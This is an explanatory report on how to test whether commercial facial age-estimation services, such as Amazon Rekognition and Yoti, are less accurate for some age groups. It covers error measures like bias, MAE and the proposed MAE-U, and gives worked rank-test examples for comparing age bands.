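# Testing whether commercial facial age-estimation services are less accurate for some age groups

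## What do facial age-estimation services return?

Facial age estimation uses software to estimate a person's age from a photograph or video frame of their face. Companies sell it either as one feature of a general image-analysis service, which programmers use over the internet through an API (application programming interface), or as a dedicated age check that websites and shops build into their own products. Demand has grown with laws such as the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms that host pornography and some other harmful content to keep children out. The regulator, Ofcom, counts facial age estimation among its "highly effective" methods, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, and Instagram, Sony PlayStation and OnlyFans have deployed it. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a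 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists other uses, including compiling visitor statistics, adapting advertising displays to the viewer, checking that a passport photograph is recent, and assessing asylum seekers without papers.

A service may estimate a 30-year-old man's age accurately but be far off for a 15-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman, and the average error across all ages would hide the difference. How to test for this gap depends first on the form of the service's output.

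### From photograph to estimate

POST describes three steps. Someone takes or uploads an image of a face, software converts the image into a numerical representation, and a model trained on faces of known age estimates an age or age range from this representation. Commercial age checks add further steps, as Rijo explains in *Explaining facial age estimation* (2026). A face detector first locates the head in the frame, and a liveness check then tests whether a living person is in front of the camera rather than a printed photograph or a replayed video. Finally, a decision rule converts the model's estimate into permission or refusal.

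A service must detect a face before it can estimate an age. Detection means finding where the faces are in a picture, usually as boxes given in pixel coordinates. Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data* gives a minimum face size of 36 by 36 pixels in an ordinary image, and the detector misses anything smaller. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns that its detector may miss faces that are turned away or partly hidden. Detection is necessary because, as Hanaoka and colleagues point out, a deep neural network will process any array of pixels, whatever the picture shows. An age model on its own could return an age for a photograph of a tree. Amazon's service, Rekognition, therefore supplies a confidence score with each face. AWS's *FaceDetail* defines this score as confidence that the box contains a face, so a score of 99 does not mean that the age estimate is reliable.

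Faces that the detector misses drop out of any later comparison. If one age group's photographs include more blurred or turned faces, the test may cover only that group's easier pictures and make the service look more accurate for that group than it is. The loss is small on posed photographs. In the NIST tests, six algorithms failed to process at most 0.2% of the photographs of 18- to 24-year-olds in each of four collections. Yoti's *Facial Age Estimation White Paper* (2025), from a British company that specialises in age checks, reports that 99% of people who submit a picture by phone get an estimate.

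Face recognition is a separate task that establishes who a person is. It needs at least two images, because the software compares a new photograph with an earlier one, whereas age estimation needs only one. The distinction matters legally because stricter privacy rules can apply to data that identify a person. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, tested how well age models could tell whether two photographs show the same person. With the threshold set so that 1% of pairs of strangers passed as matches, a recognition model rejected 0.23% of genuine pairs on the easiest benchmark, and the age estimators rejected between 27% and 95%. Marshalkin, who works for the age-check vendor Sumsub, concludes that age estimators cannot identify individuals. However, a model with no identity information would reject about 99% of genuine pairs at that threshold, so the best age estimator, Sumsub's own, retains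 some information about identity.

### A number, a range, or a yes or no

The simplest output is a single number. SkyBiometry, for example, returns an "estimated age in years". Of the six algorithms in the 2024 NIST report, three gave whole years and three gave fractions of a year. Whole-year estimates are slightly less accurate when the tester knows the exact date of birth. Any whole-year estimate for a boy of fifteen and a half will be off by at least half a year.

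Amazon Rekognition returns an age range as two whole numbers, Low and High. In the examples in AWS's *AgeRange*, a five-year-old might receive 4–6 and a six-year-old 4–8. The documentation doesn't say how likely the true age is to fall within the range. A tester could score the midpoint, which gives 5 and 6 in these examples, both exactly right. A tester could instead count whether the range contains the true age, which also gives two correct answers, but this method favours services that return wide ranges. Some services return a single estimate with a margin. Rijo cites Ofcom's illustration of a prediction of 25 with a margin of two years, which places the person between 23 and 27. Alibaba Cloud's sample output includes a field named AgeSD, with a value of 15 for one face; the name suggests a standard deviation, a measure of spread around the estimate.

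Many age checks return only a yes or no on whether a person appears to meet an age limit. Because estimates are imprecise, operators usually set this limit, called the "challenge age", above the legal age. If the legal age is 18 and the challenge age is 25, anyone estimated to be 25 or older passes, and everyone else has to prove their age another way, such as with a passport. A tester can use these answers to count wrong passes and unnecessary challenges, but not to measure how many years the software was off by. The yes or no usually comes from a numerical age estimate. Five of the six developers in the first NIST round built the yes-or-no function by calling their own age estimator, according to Rijo. Hanaoka and colleagues found that the yes-or-no functions did no better than comparing an estimated age with the limit.

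### Who a gap harms

When a service overestimates teenagers' ages, it lets some of them buy alcohol, gamble or view pornography. The share of people under the legal age who get through this way is the wrong-pass rate, which NIST calls the false positive rate. Hanaoka and colleagues tested six algorithms from late 2023 on photographs from US immigration offices. Depending on the algorithm, 4.7% to 35.3% of 17-year-olds received an estimate of 25 or more.

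The opposite error is to challenge an adult. A 27-year-old woman who looks younger has to show ID that the law does not require of her, and she may be shut out altogether if she has no official photo ID. A higher challenge age wrongly passes fewer teenagers but challenges more adults. For the Yoti algorithm in the same report, raising the challenge age from 25 to 31 cut the weighted wrong-pass rate from 2.9% to 0.3% and raised the share of adults challenged from 8.2% to 19.9%.

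Errors cause different harms for old people. Estimating a 75-year-old woman's age as 60 makes no difference at a bar, but it distorts visitor statistics and the choice of advertisements, and it could upset a check on whether a passport photograph is recent. Hanaoka and colleagues say that software should ideally work as well on old people as on young people, but they consider this less important in practice because many applications concern people near a particular age. The stakes are highest in asylum cases, where the UK Home Office plans to test age estimation in 2026 and may use it in an advisory role from 2027. POST notes that children can lose safeguarding protections if officials wrongly treat them as adults. There may also be a danger to children who are housed with an adult mistaken for a child.

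### Which services still return an age in 2026

Amazon Rekognition returns an age range only if the programmer asks for it. Its standard response contains the position, pose and image quality of the face. The large Chinese providers also offer age. Tencent Cloud's *DetectFaceAttributes*, which the company updated in May 2026, includes age alongside gender, expression and a "beauty" score, and Alibaba Cloud's face detection reports an age too. *Face Attributes*, an undated product page for Face++, the face-analysis platform of the Chinese company Megvii, lists age first among the attributes it offers.

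Microsoft has withdrawn age estimation from general sale. In June 2022 it announced that its Face service would stop inferring age, gender, emotional state and several other attributes, saying that such inferences could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using the attributes. The company kept them for controlled accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. Its current documentation is slightly less restrictive on age than the announcement was. It lists emotion and gender as "retired" but age as "limited", and a customer with a "responsible use case" may apply by email. However, age is not on the list of attributes that the detection service can return. An outside researcher therefore cannot ordinarily repeat an older test of Microsoft's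 age estimates, and results from before mid-2023 describe a product no longer on general sale.

Google's Cloud Vision service detects faces but does not estimate their age. Google Cloud's *Detect faces* describes ratings for joy, sorrow, anger and surprise, and says the service does not recognize specific individuals. The full list of outputs for a face, in Google Cloud's *Google::Cloud::Vision::V1::FaceAnnotation*, also includes items such as headwear, blur and head angle, but has no field for age.

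Specialist firms now account for much of the activity. Yoti returns an estimate in about a second, says it has done more than 850 million checks worldwide, and offers a smaller model that runs on a phone or a self-checkout without an internet connection. NIST still tests algorithms from such firms. Its *daon_001*, a report card on a model that the Irish company Daon submitted in November 2025, was updated in April 2026. These tests cover prototypes that developers choose to submit, which may differ from the versions on sale. Amazon was not among the six developers in the 2024 report.

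### The vocabulary of error

Testing whether a service is less accurate for some age groups means comparing its estimates with people's known ages, then checking whether chance alone could explain the differences between groups. The terms below are used throughout the report. The examples use one woman, born in March 1959 and photographed in June 2026, and a comparison that includes people her age.

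| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True age | Age counted from the date of birth | She is 67. |
| Apparent age | How old people judge the face to look | Strangers who see her photograph guess 61 on average. |
| Age band | A range of true ages whose members the analyst treats as one group | She belongs to the band 60 to 69. |
| Signed error | Estimated age minus true age | The service returns 60, an error of −7 years. |
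| Absolute error | The size of the error, ignoring its sign | Her absolute error is 7 years. |
| Null hypothesis | The assumption of no difference, which the test tries to reject | Absolute errors have the same distribution at 60 to 69 as at 30 to 39. |
| P-value | The probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true | With p = 0.03, about 3 samples in 100 would show such a difference although no real gap exists. |
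| Significance level | The limit, fixed before the test, at or below which a p-value leads the analyst to reject the null hypothesis | At a level of 0.05, a p-value of 0.03 leads to rejection. |

A person's apparent age can differ from their true age for years. The artist Noah Kalina has taken a self-portrait every day since 2000, and Hanaoka and colleagues at NIST ran six algorithms on 1,991 of the pictures. All six overestimated Kalina's age, typically by around five years, in photographs that span two decades. The team could not establish the cause. Kalina may look old for his age, or the algorithms may respond to something outside the face. The results show that error may depend on the particular person as much as on the age band, so a test of each band needs many different people and not just many photographs.

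Signed and absolute errors answer different questions once a tester averages them. If a service makes one person four years too old and another four years too young, the mean signed error, or bias, is zero, while the mean absolute error (MAE) is four years. In symbols, for N photographs,

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |estimated age − true age|.

Real data show the same contrast. On some six million visa photographs in the NIST report, an algorithm from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology had a bias of only −0.19 years because its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, but its mean absolute error (MAE) was 4.54 years. The choice of measure can therefore affect the results of a comparison across age bands.

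An MAE is an average, so estimates for individual people can be much further out. Yoti reports an MAE of 1.3 years for children aged 6 to 12 and explains this as meaning that the estimate would fall within 1.3 years of their age, which is true of the average error but not necessarily of each child's estimate. According to a 2026 study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, quoted by POST, software with an average error of one to two years could still take a 12-year-old for 14 or a 16-year-old for 18.

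P-values are also easy to misread. The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. A p-value also does not measure how many years a service's error differs between two age bands. And a p-value above the significance level does not establish that the service is equally accurate for both bands, since a test with too few photographs can easily miss a real gap.

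## Which measure of error should be compared across age bands?

A test can detect a gap only in the measure it compares, and a service can look worse for old people on one measure but no worse on another, even when both are calculated from the same estimates. In the invented example below, a service estimates the ages of five people in each of three age bands. SD is the standard deviation of the signed errors, which measures how widely they scatter around their average.

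| Band | Signed errors (years) | Bias | SD | MAE | Median absolute error | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 | −4, −4, −4, −4, −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0% | 100% |
| 40 to 49 | −5, −5, 0, +5, +5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 100% |
| 60 to 69 | 0, 0, 0, 0, +20 | +4 | 8.9 | 4 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

All three bands have an MAE of four years, so a tester who compared MAEs would find no gap. But the service underestimates the age of everyone in their twenties by four years, guesses too high for some people in their forties and too low for others, and gets four of the five people in their sixties exactly right but misses the fifth by 20 years. The service is most accurate for people in their sixties if the tester counts estimates within three years of the true age, but least accurate for them if the tolerance is five years.

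### Bias, spread and mean absolute error

Let e be the signed error for one photograph and N the number of photographs in the band. Then

bias = (1/N) × Σ e

SD = √( Σ (e − bias)² / (N − 1) )

Bias shows whether a service tends to overestimate or underestimate age, but a single figure for all ages can hide opposite errors in young and old people. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) describes SwinAge, a model that India's identity authority developed to flag false dates of birth. On AgeDB, a public collection of celebrity photographs, the model's overall bias was only −0.08 years, but it overestimated the ages of people under 20 by an average of 4.77 years and underestimated the ages of people aged 60 and over by an average of 3.74 years. Errors can also cancel out within one wide age band, for example if a service overestimates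 the ages of 18-year-olds and underestimates those of 29-year-olds.

MAE depends on both bias and spread. A bias that is small relative to the spread barely affects it, while a large one accounts for nearly all of it. If errors follow a normal distribution with an SD of five years, the MAE is 4.0 years with no bias, 4.3 with a bias of two years, 5.8 with a bias of five and 10.1 with a bias of ten.

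A few very large errors can also raise the MAE. The median absolute error, which is the middle value when the absolute errors are sorted by size, is much less sensitive to them. Hanaoka and colleagues report both figures for the NIST tests. An algorithm from the company Dermalog had an MAE of 3.8 years and a median absolute error of 3.0 years on police photographs of people aged 18 to 24.

Published SDs need more care, because testers calculate them in different ways. NIST takes the SD of the absolute errors, not of the signed ones. If an algorithm were always wrong by exactly five years, half the time too high and half the time too low, its SD would be zero by NIST's definition and about five years by the formula above.

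*Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies*, a report from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, recommends giving MAE and SD together instead of the usual MAE alone. This is an improvement, but the two measures still don't show whether a service overestimates or underestimates age. A service that estimated every 16-year-old as 20 would have the same MAE and SD as one that estimated every 16-year-old as 12, but only the overestimates would let children past an age check.

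### Shares of correct estimates

Many audits instead count how many estimates are right. One way is to allow a tolerance of k years:

within-k accuracy = (number of photographs with |e| ≤ k) / N

The result also depends on whether an error exactly equal to the tolerance counts as accurate. Hanaoka and colleagues at NIST count only errors below the tolerance, so an error of exactly four years fails a four-year test. When ages and estimates are whole numbers, the formula above allows nine possible errors, from −4 to +4, while NIST's version allows seven, from −3 to +3.

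A fixed tolerance also measures accuracy better at some ages than at others. On photographs from India's identity system, SwinAge had a mean absolute error of 0.75 years for children up to five, 2.07 for people aged 15 to 20 and 3.76 for those aged 55 to 65. With a tolerance of four years, almost every estimate for the small children would count as correct, and their average error could double with hardly any change in the score. Reporting results at several tolerances, chosen before the test, gives a fuller picture than using one.

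Another way is to sort the estimates into bands:

correct-band accuracy = (number of photographs whose estimated age falls in the band of the true age) / N

The share of estimates that fall in the correct age band depends heavily on the width of the bands. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) uses a photograph collection called Adience, which has eight unequal bands: 0–2, 3–7, 8–14, 15–24, 25–35, 36–45, 46–59 and 60 or over. An error of four years in either direction puts a 5-year-old outside the 3–7 band but leaves a 52-year-old within the 46–59 band.

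If true ages are evenly distributed over a band of w whole years, and every estimate is wrong by d years, then a share (w − d)/w of the estimates falls in the correct band. With errors of four years, that is 20% for the band 3–7, 43% for 8–14 and 71% for 46–59. A service with the same error at every age would therefore appear more than three times as accurate for people aged 46–59 as for children aged 3–7. The top band has no upper limit, so even larger errors can count as correct, such as an estimate of 61 for an 85-year-old man.

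Bands of equal width would remove this distortion but not the effect of the boundaries. If a band runs from 20 to 39, an estimate of 41 for a 39-year-old counts as wrong, while an estimate of 39 for a 20-year-old counts as right. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) includes a check of FairFace, an open model that sorts faces into age bands. FairFace put about 86% of faces in one collection of adults in the correct band, and most mistakes fell in a neighbouring band, such as 40–59 instead of 20–39. The study concludes that errors cluster near the boundaries. That is likely, but when bands are 20 years wide, an error of one band can also be large. A 22-year-old classed as 40–59 is at least 18 years out.

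With Adience, a tester can only measure correct-band accuracy, because the labels are age bands that an outside evaluator assigned by looking at the faces. Without dates of birth, a tester cannot calculate an error in years, and the score reflects agreement with one person's impression of each face.

### What a midpoint loses

Amazon Rekognition returns an age range, but the formulas for errors in years use a single estimated age, so testers often replace each range with its midpoint, which discards the width. The ranges 4–6 and 4–8 in AWS's examples become 5 and 6, which look equally precise although the second range is twice as wide. If the ranges widened with age, the service could become much less precise for old people without any change in the midpoint's error.

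The width of the range also matters at an age limit. The ranges 16–24 and 19–21 have the same midpoint, 20, but only 19–21 lies wholly above 18. AWS describes Low and High only as the lowest and highest estimated ages, and does not say that the midpoint is the most likely age. A fuller test would report, for each age band, how often the range contains the true age and the range's average width. Both figures are needed because a wider range is more likely to contain the true age.

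Measured accuracy depends heavily on how estimates are scored. In an older audit, *Saving Face* (2020), Raji and colleagues tested several companies' services on photographs of celebrities. They found that the services from Amazon and Clarifai, an image-recognition company, classified age little better than chance. The level of chance depends on the tolerance, which is how many years off an estimate can be and still count as correct. Someone who picked a whole number at random from 20 to 69 would come within four years of a 45-year-old's age 18% of the time, and within ten years 42% of the time.

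In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) reused the same 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. They replaced Amazon's ranges, which were 10 to 18 years wide, with their midpoints, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell within four years of the true age. Only Microsoft's service got more than half right. Age accuracy was lower than in *Saving Face* by 17.46 percentage points for Amazon and 21.22 points for Microsoft.

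Jaiswal and colleagues call this fall alarming and suggest that the companies may have harmed age estimation while improving other functions, though they note that nobody could confirm this without access to the software. Stricter scoring could explain part of the fall. If Amazon returned 30–46 for a 32-year-old, the range would contain the true age, but its midpoint of 38 would be six years too high and fail the four-year test. A range 10 to 18 years wide extends five to nine years either side of its midpoint, so the four-year test is always stricter than checking whether the range contains the true age. A difference between two audits' results is weak evidence that a service has changed unless both audits score ranges in the same way.

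### The case against MAE

Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026), in *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*, object to MAE on the grounds that it mixes two separate faults, bias and imprecision (the scatter of the estimates). Two faces whose estimates scatter equally can have very different MAEs if one has a larger bias. Bias varies with age, as people and software tend to overestimate the ages of young adults and underestimate those of old ones. A higher MAE for older faces could therefore be mistaken for a loss of precision when only the bias is larger.

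They propose the "mean absolute unbiased error", or MAE-U. It uses the distance of each estimate from the face's average perceived age instead of its true age. If J observers judge a face and x is one observer's estimate, then for that face

average perceived age = (1/J) × Σ x

MAE-U = (1/J) × Σ |x − average perceived age|

Suppose three people guess 50, 52 and 54 for a woman of 60. The bias is −8 and the MAE is 8, but the MAE-U is only 1.3 because the guesses are close together. The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive quantities such as length or weight. Researchers there normally measure precision by asking one person to judge the same object many times. This works badly with faces because people remember them, so Ganel and colleagues use single judgements from many people instead.

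Thirty students estimated the ages of 240 faces, 80 each from the age bands 20–39, 40–59 and 60–79. All the faces were white and had neutral expressions. Ten open-source age models then estimated the ages of the same faces. In a further experiment, 70 people recruited online estimated the ages of a new set of faces aged 18 to 89.

Errors measured by MAE rose with age for both people and models. When measured by MAE-U, people's errors rose until about 60 and then fell, in both sets of faces, while the models' errors kept rising. People did better than the models only on faces in their seventies. Ganel and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and other signs of age accumulate and help human observers, whereas the models were trained on too few old faces.

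For people, however, a lower MAE-U means only that observers agree more closely, not that they are more accurate. If every student had answered 65 for every old face, the MAE-U would have been zero. The fall after 60 was also modest, with a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between faces in their sixties and seventies in each experiment.

### Does MAE-U measure a model's own precision?

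The study's methods define perceived age as the mean of all the estimates for a face, with people and models analysed as separate groups. A model's MAE-U is therefore its average distance from the mean of the ten models, not from its own typical error. The table shows how much this matters, using the published results of four of the ten models for the youngest and oldest groups of faces.

| Model | Ages | Bias | SD of signed error | MAE | MAE-U |
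|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiVOLO v2 | 20–39 | +1.65 | 3.04 | 2.78 | 1.29 |
| MiVOLO v2 | 60–79 | −1.35 | 3.71 | 3.26 | 4.54 |
| DEX | 20–39 | −0.86 | 3.38 | 2.73 | 3.11 |
| DEX | 60–79 | −7.55 | 4.29 | 7.70 | 2.53 |
| MobileNet V3 | 20–39 | +0.40 | 3.69 | 3.10 | 2.27 |
| MobileNet V3 | 60–79 | −0.70 | 6.94 | 5.56 | 5.94 |
| DeepFace | 20–39 | +4.38 | 3.94 | 4.93 | 2.84 |
| DeepFace | 60–79 | −20.96 | 6.51 | 20.96 | 15.18 |

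DeepFace underestimated old faces by 20.96 years on average. Its MAE is also 20.96, so it underestimated every one of them. The SD of its errors is 6.51 years. The average absolute distance from a mean cannot exceed the SD, so MAE-U would be at most about 6.5 if it measured DeepFace's own scatter, but the published value is 15.18.

DeepFace's distance from the other models explains the difference. The ten models' average bias for old faces was −5.65 years, and DeepFace's was 15.3 years below that, which nearly matches its MAE-U. (The gap should not exceed the MAE-U, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent, perhaps because a few estimates were missing.) Most of DeepFace's supposedly unbiased error is therefore its own bias relative to the group's average, which was itself biased.

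The same problem makes accurate models look worse. MiVOLO v2 had the lowest MAE of the ten on old faces, 3.26 years, but its MAE-U was higher, at 4.54, because its estimates were close to the true ages and the group's were not. DEX had the lowest MAE-U on old faces, although it underestimated their ages by more than seven years. Its MAE nearly tripled between the youngest and oldest groups while its MAE-U fell, so an auditor who relied on MAE-U would wrongly conclude that DEX is more accurate for old people than for young people.

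The study's main result for software, the rise in MAE-U for old faces, therefore shows that the ten models disagree more about those faces. Much of the disagreement comes from their different biases, and DeepFace alone contributes about a quarter of the total. Treating many observers' judgements as repeated judgements by one observer is a reasonable approximation for 30 students of similar age, but much less reasonable for ten programs with different designs and partly different training photographs.

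In an audit of one service, MAE-U is always zero, because each photograph has only one estimate and the average perceived age is that estimate. A tester could use perceived ages from a panel of people instead, but that would measure whether the service agrees with human observers, which is different from whether it estimates true age correctly. On APPA-REAL, a collection labelled with both true and apparent ages, Athar and colleagues found that SwinAge's MAE was 4.75 years against true age and 4.22 against apparent age.

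### Measures for an audit of one service

Ganel and colleagues are right that MAE does not separate bias from imprecision, but an auditor can do so without MAE-U by reporting the bias and the SD of the signed errors for each band. This is useful for models such as DEX and MobileNet V3, which both have a much higher MAE for old faces than for young ones. For DEX, the SD rises only from 3.38 to 4.29 years, and most of the gap comes from a bias of −7.55 years for old faces. Adding a constant to its estimates for old people might remove much of the gap. The same kind of correction would not fix the problem for MobileNet V3, which has almost no bias at either age but an SD that nearly doubles.

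The SD includes both the software's own variation and real differences between people who look young or old for their age. To isolate the software's variation, a tester needs several photographs of the same person at the same age. Hanaoka and colleagues used 1,688 frames from a one-minute video of a colleague, and the estimates varied considerably even while he sat almost still. In Noah Kalina's daily self-portraits, the estimated age changed by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 years from one picture to the next, depending on the algorithm.

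For every age band, an audit should give the bias, the SD of the signed errors and the MAE, along with the number of people in the band and the number of photographs that produced no estimate. The median absolute error is also useful where a few very large errors could dominate the mean. Within-k accuracy helps readers who want to know how often an estimate is close enough, provided the tester uses the same tolerances for every band. Correct-band accuracy is a last resort for photographs of people whose ages are known only as bands.

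These averages are not enough when a service controls access to something. SwinAge's MAE across all ages was 2.94 years on the Indian identity photographs, yet it estimated 21.4% of people aged 60 or over as under 60, which could cast suspicion on a pensioner's application. It estimated only 2.35% of adults as under 18. People declared these ages to the authority themselves, so some of the apparent errors may be false declarations. *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies*, from the DRCF (a forum of UK regulators), is a companion to the ICO report. It proposes that providers accompany a headline accuracy figure with the MAE, the SD and the true positive rate, which is the share of eligible people whom the check correctly accepts. For an age limit that protects children, the wrong-pass rate at each age matters at least as much.

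Bias, SD and MAE each summarise a whole band in one figure, but a rank test uses a value for every photograph. To compare accuracy, that value should be the absolute error. A rank test on signed errors would instead test whether the service's estimates tend to be higher, relative to true age, in one band than in another, and it could show a large difference between two bands with identical absolute errors.

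## How do rank tests compare age bands?

Absolute errors can't be below zero, and most are a few years, but a handful may be 20 years or more. Tests that compare averages, such as the t-test, depend on the average and on an estimate of how much the errors vary, and in a small sample one extreme error can change both. Rank tests replace each error with its position in the sorted list, so the smallest error has rank 1, the next smallest rank 2, and so on.

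The errors in this table are invented so that the reader can check each step by hand. They are one service's errors in estimating the ages of 18 different people from photographs.

| Band | Absolute errors (years) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 18–29 | 0.5, 1.2, 2.0, 2.6, 3.1, 4.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| B: 40–49 | 1.6, 2.3, 3.5, 4.0, 5.2, 6.1 | 3.8 | 3.75 |
| C: 65 and over | 3.8, 4.9, 6.7, 7.5, 8.8, 11.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

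Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for bands B and C. If the service had been wrong by 40 years instead of 11 for the last person in band C, the gap between the two averages would grow from 3.3 to 8.2 years, but the p-value would rise to about 0.21 because the larger error would also greatly increase the estimated spread. A rank test would give the same result in both cases, because that person's error would still be the largest and have the highest rank.

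A weakness of rank tests is that they ignore the size of the errors beyond their order. They cannot distinguish a service whose worst error is 11 years from one whose worst error is 40, so they do not replace the MAE. A large audit can still use a t-test when the errors are skewed. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test*, points out that Welch's t-test works well in large samples even when the data are far from normal. When each band has hundreds of people, Welch's test is a more direct way than a rank test to check whether two bands have the same MAE.

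### One test for all the bands

The Kruskal–Wallis test checks whether the errors in all the bands could come from a single distribution. The tester ranks all 18 errors together, then adds up the ranks in each band.

| Band | Ranks | Rank sum | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 11 | 31 | 5.2 |
| B | 3, 5, 8, 10, 13, 14 | 53 | 8.8 |
| C | 9, 12, 15, 16, 17, 18 | 87 | 14.5 |

If age made no difference, each band's mean rank would tend to be close to the overall mean of 9.5. The test statistic, H, measures how far the bands depart from it. With N people in total and nᵢ people in band i,

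H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × Σ nᵢ × (mean rank of band i − (N + 1)/2)²

In the example, H = 9.31. When the null hypothesis is true, H approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bands minus one. With three bands, there are two degrees of freedom and p = 0.0095, so errors ranked this unevenly would be rare if all three bands shared one distribution.

The result does not show which bands differ. Band C could differ from both of the others, or the errors could rise steadily with age. The tester has to compare the bands in pairs to find out.

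### Comparing two bands

The rank-sum test has two equivalent forms. Frank Wilcoxon published one in 1945 that uses the sum of the ranks in one group. Henry Mann and Donald Whitney published the other in 1947. Their statistic, U, is easier to interpret because it is a count of pairs.

Bands B and C have six people each, so there are 36 ways to pair someone from B with someone from C. The person from C has the larger error in all but five of these pairs, so U = 5. The five exceptions involve the three largest errors in B: 4.0 is larger than one error in C (3.8), and 5.2 and 6.1 are each larger than two (3.8 and 4.9). The tester can also calculate U by ranking only these 12 people. The ranks in B add up to 26, and subtracting 21, the lowest possible sum for six people, leaves 5.

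The exact p-value also comes from counting. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the 12 ranks belong to band B, and all are equally likely if the two bands have the same distribution. U is 5 or less in 19 of them, and 31 or more, which is equally extreme in the opposite direction, in another 19. The two-sided p-value is therefore 38/924, or 0.041.

| Pair | U (pairs in which the younger person's error is larger) | Exact two-sided p | Probability of superiority |
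|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 0.180 | 27/36 = 0.75 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.0043 | 35/36 = 0.97 |
| B and C | 5 | 0.041 | 31/36 = 0.86 |

These p-values are uncorrected for the number of tests, which is the subject of the next section.

The last column gives the probability of superiority: the chance that a random person from the older band has a larger error than a random person from the younger one. "Superiority" here means only a larger number, which for errors is worse. If X is an error from the younger band and Y an error from the older band, the definition is

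θ = P(X < Y) + ½ P(X = Y)

With U counted as in the table, and a tied pair adding a half, the estimate is

θ = 1 − U / (n₁ × n₂)

A value of 0.5 means that neither band tends to have larger errors. Karch compares the calculation to a contest in which every member of one group plays every member of the other. Band C wins 31 of its 36 matches against band B, and a draw would give each side half a point.

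The estimate is very uncertain because there are so few people. *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (Oku, 2026) gives several formulas for a 95% confidence interval. The simplest gives an interval of 0.61 to 1.11 for the B and C probability, but a probability can't exceed 1. A formula that keeps the interval between 0 and 1 gives 0.50 to 0.98, which ranges from even odds to near certainty.

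### Larger samples and tied errors

Counting every arrangement soon becomes impractical, because two groups of 100 people have more than 10⁵⁸ of them. In larger samples U is approximately normal when the null hypothesis is true, so the tester can calculate

z = (U − n₁n₂/2) / √( n₁n₂(N + 1)/12 )

where N is now the number of people in the two bands together. For B and C, z = (5 − 18)/6.24 = −2.08 and p = 0.037, fairly close to the exact value of 0.041. The approximation is worse for A and C, where it gives 0.0065 instead of 0.0043.

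Real audits have many ties, because whole-year ages and estimates produce whole-year errors. Tied errors share the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. In a worked table in Emory University's *Non-Parametric Tests*, for instance, three equal values in sixth, seventh and eighth place all receive rank 7. Ties also make the ranks less variable, so the formula for z needs a smaller denominator. If t is the number of errors tied at a particular value, the quantity under the square root becomes

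n₁n₂/12 × [ (N + 1) − Σ(t³ − t) / (N(N − 1)) ]

For the Kruskal–Wallis test, the tester divides H by 1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(N³ − N), as OriginLab's *17.5.6.2 Algorithms (Kruskal-Wallis ANOVA)* sets out. Most statistical software makes both adjustments automatically. The adjustments are small unless a large share of the errors have the same value. If 1,000 errors were split equally among ten values, H would rise by only 1%.

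### What does a significant rank-sum result mean?

These tests compare medians only under an extra condition, usually stated as the distributions having the same shape and differing only in location. Even so, introductory guides often describe them as comparisons of medians. For example, the University of Virginia Library's *Getting Started with the Kruskal-Wallis Test* says that the test essentially determines whether the groups have the same median.

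An example adapted from Karch shows why the condition matters. Suppose 40% of the errors in one band are one year and 60% are three years, while in another band 60% are three years and 40% are ten years. The median is three years in both bands. But when one person from each band is paired at random, the person from the second band has the larger error in 64% of pairs and never has the smaller one, so θ is 0.82. With enough people, the rank-sum test will almost certainly give a significant result, and it should, because the service is less accurate for the second band.

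Karch also simulated two distributions with equal medians but different shapes. The share of significant results approached 100% as the samples grew, so with large samples, anyone who took significance to mean that the medians differed would have been wrong in nearly every test.

For absolute errors, a significant result can indicate different medians even if one age band's errors are more spread out. *Analyzing lognormal data*, a guide to a common kind of skewed, positive measurement, warns that such data rarely satisfy the same-shape condition, because distributions with larger typical values also spread out more. This is a good reason not to use the test to estimate how many years apart two medians are. But suppose the older band's errors have the same distribution as the younger band's multiplied by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a constant shift and leaves the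 ranks unchanged, so a significant result still indicates different medians. If the shapes differ in some other way, a significant result may not mean the medians differ. This can happen when a service is accurate for most old people but very wrong for a few.

The rank-sum test depends on how often a band has the larger error, not on the average size of its errors, so it does not compare MAEs either. In the previous section's invented example, people in their twenties and people in their sixties have the same MAE. But if one person is drawn at random from each band, the person in their sixties has the smaller error 80% of the time, because a single very large error accounts for all of that band's MAE. In a large sample with the same proportions, a rank test would correctly find the service more accurate for people in their sixties, and a comparison of MAEs would correctly find no gap.

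Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?*, explain that the same p-value can apply to several hypotheses, each with its own assumptions. The safest null hypothesis for the rank-sum test is that the two distributions are identical, but rejecting it shows only that they differ in some way. Testers usually want to know whether θ differs from 0.5, and the ordinary test can be unreliable for that question.

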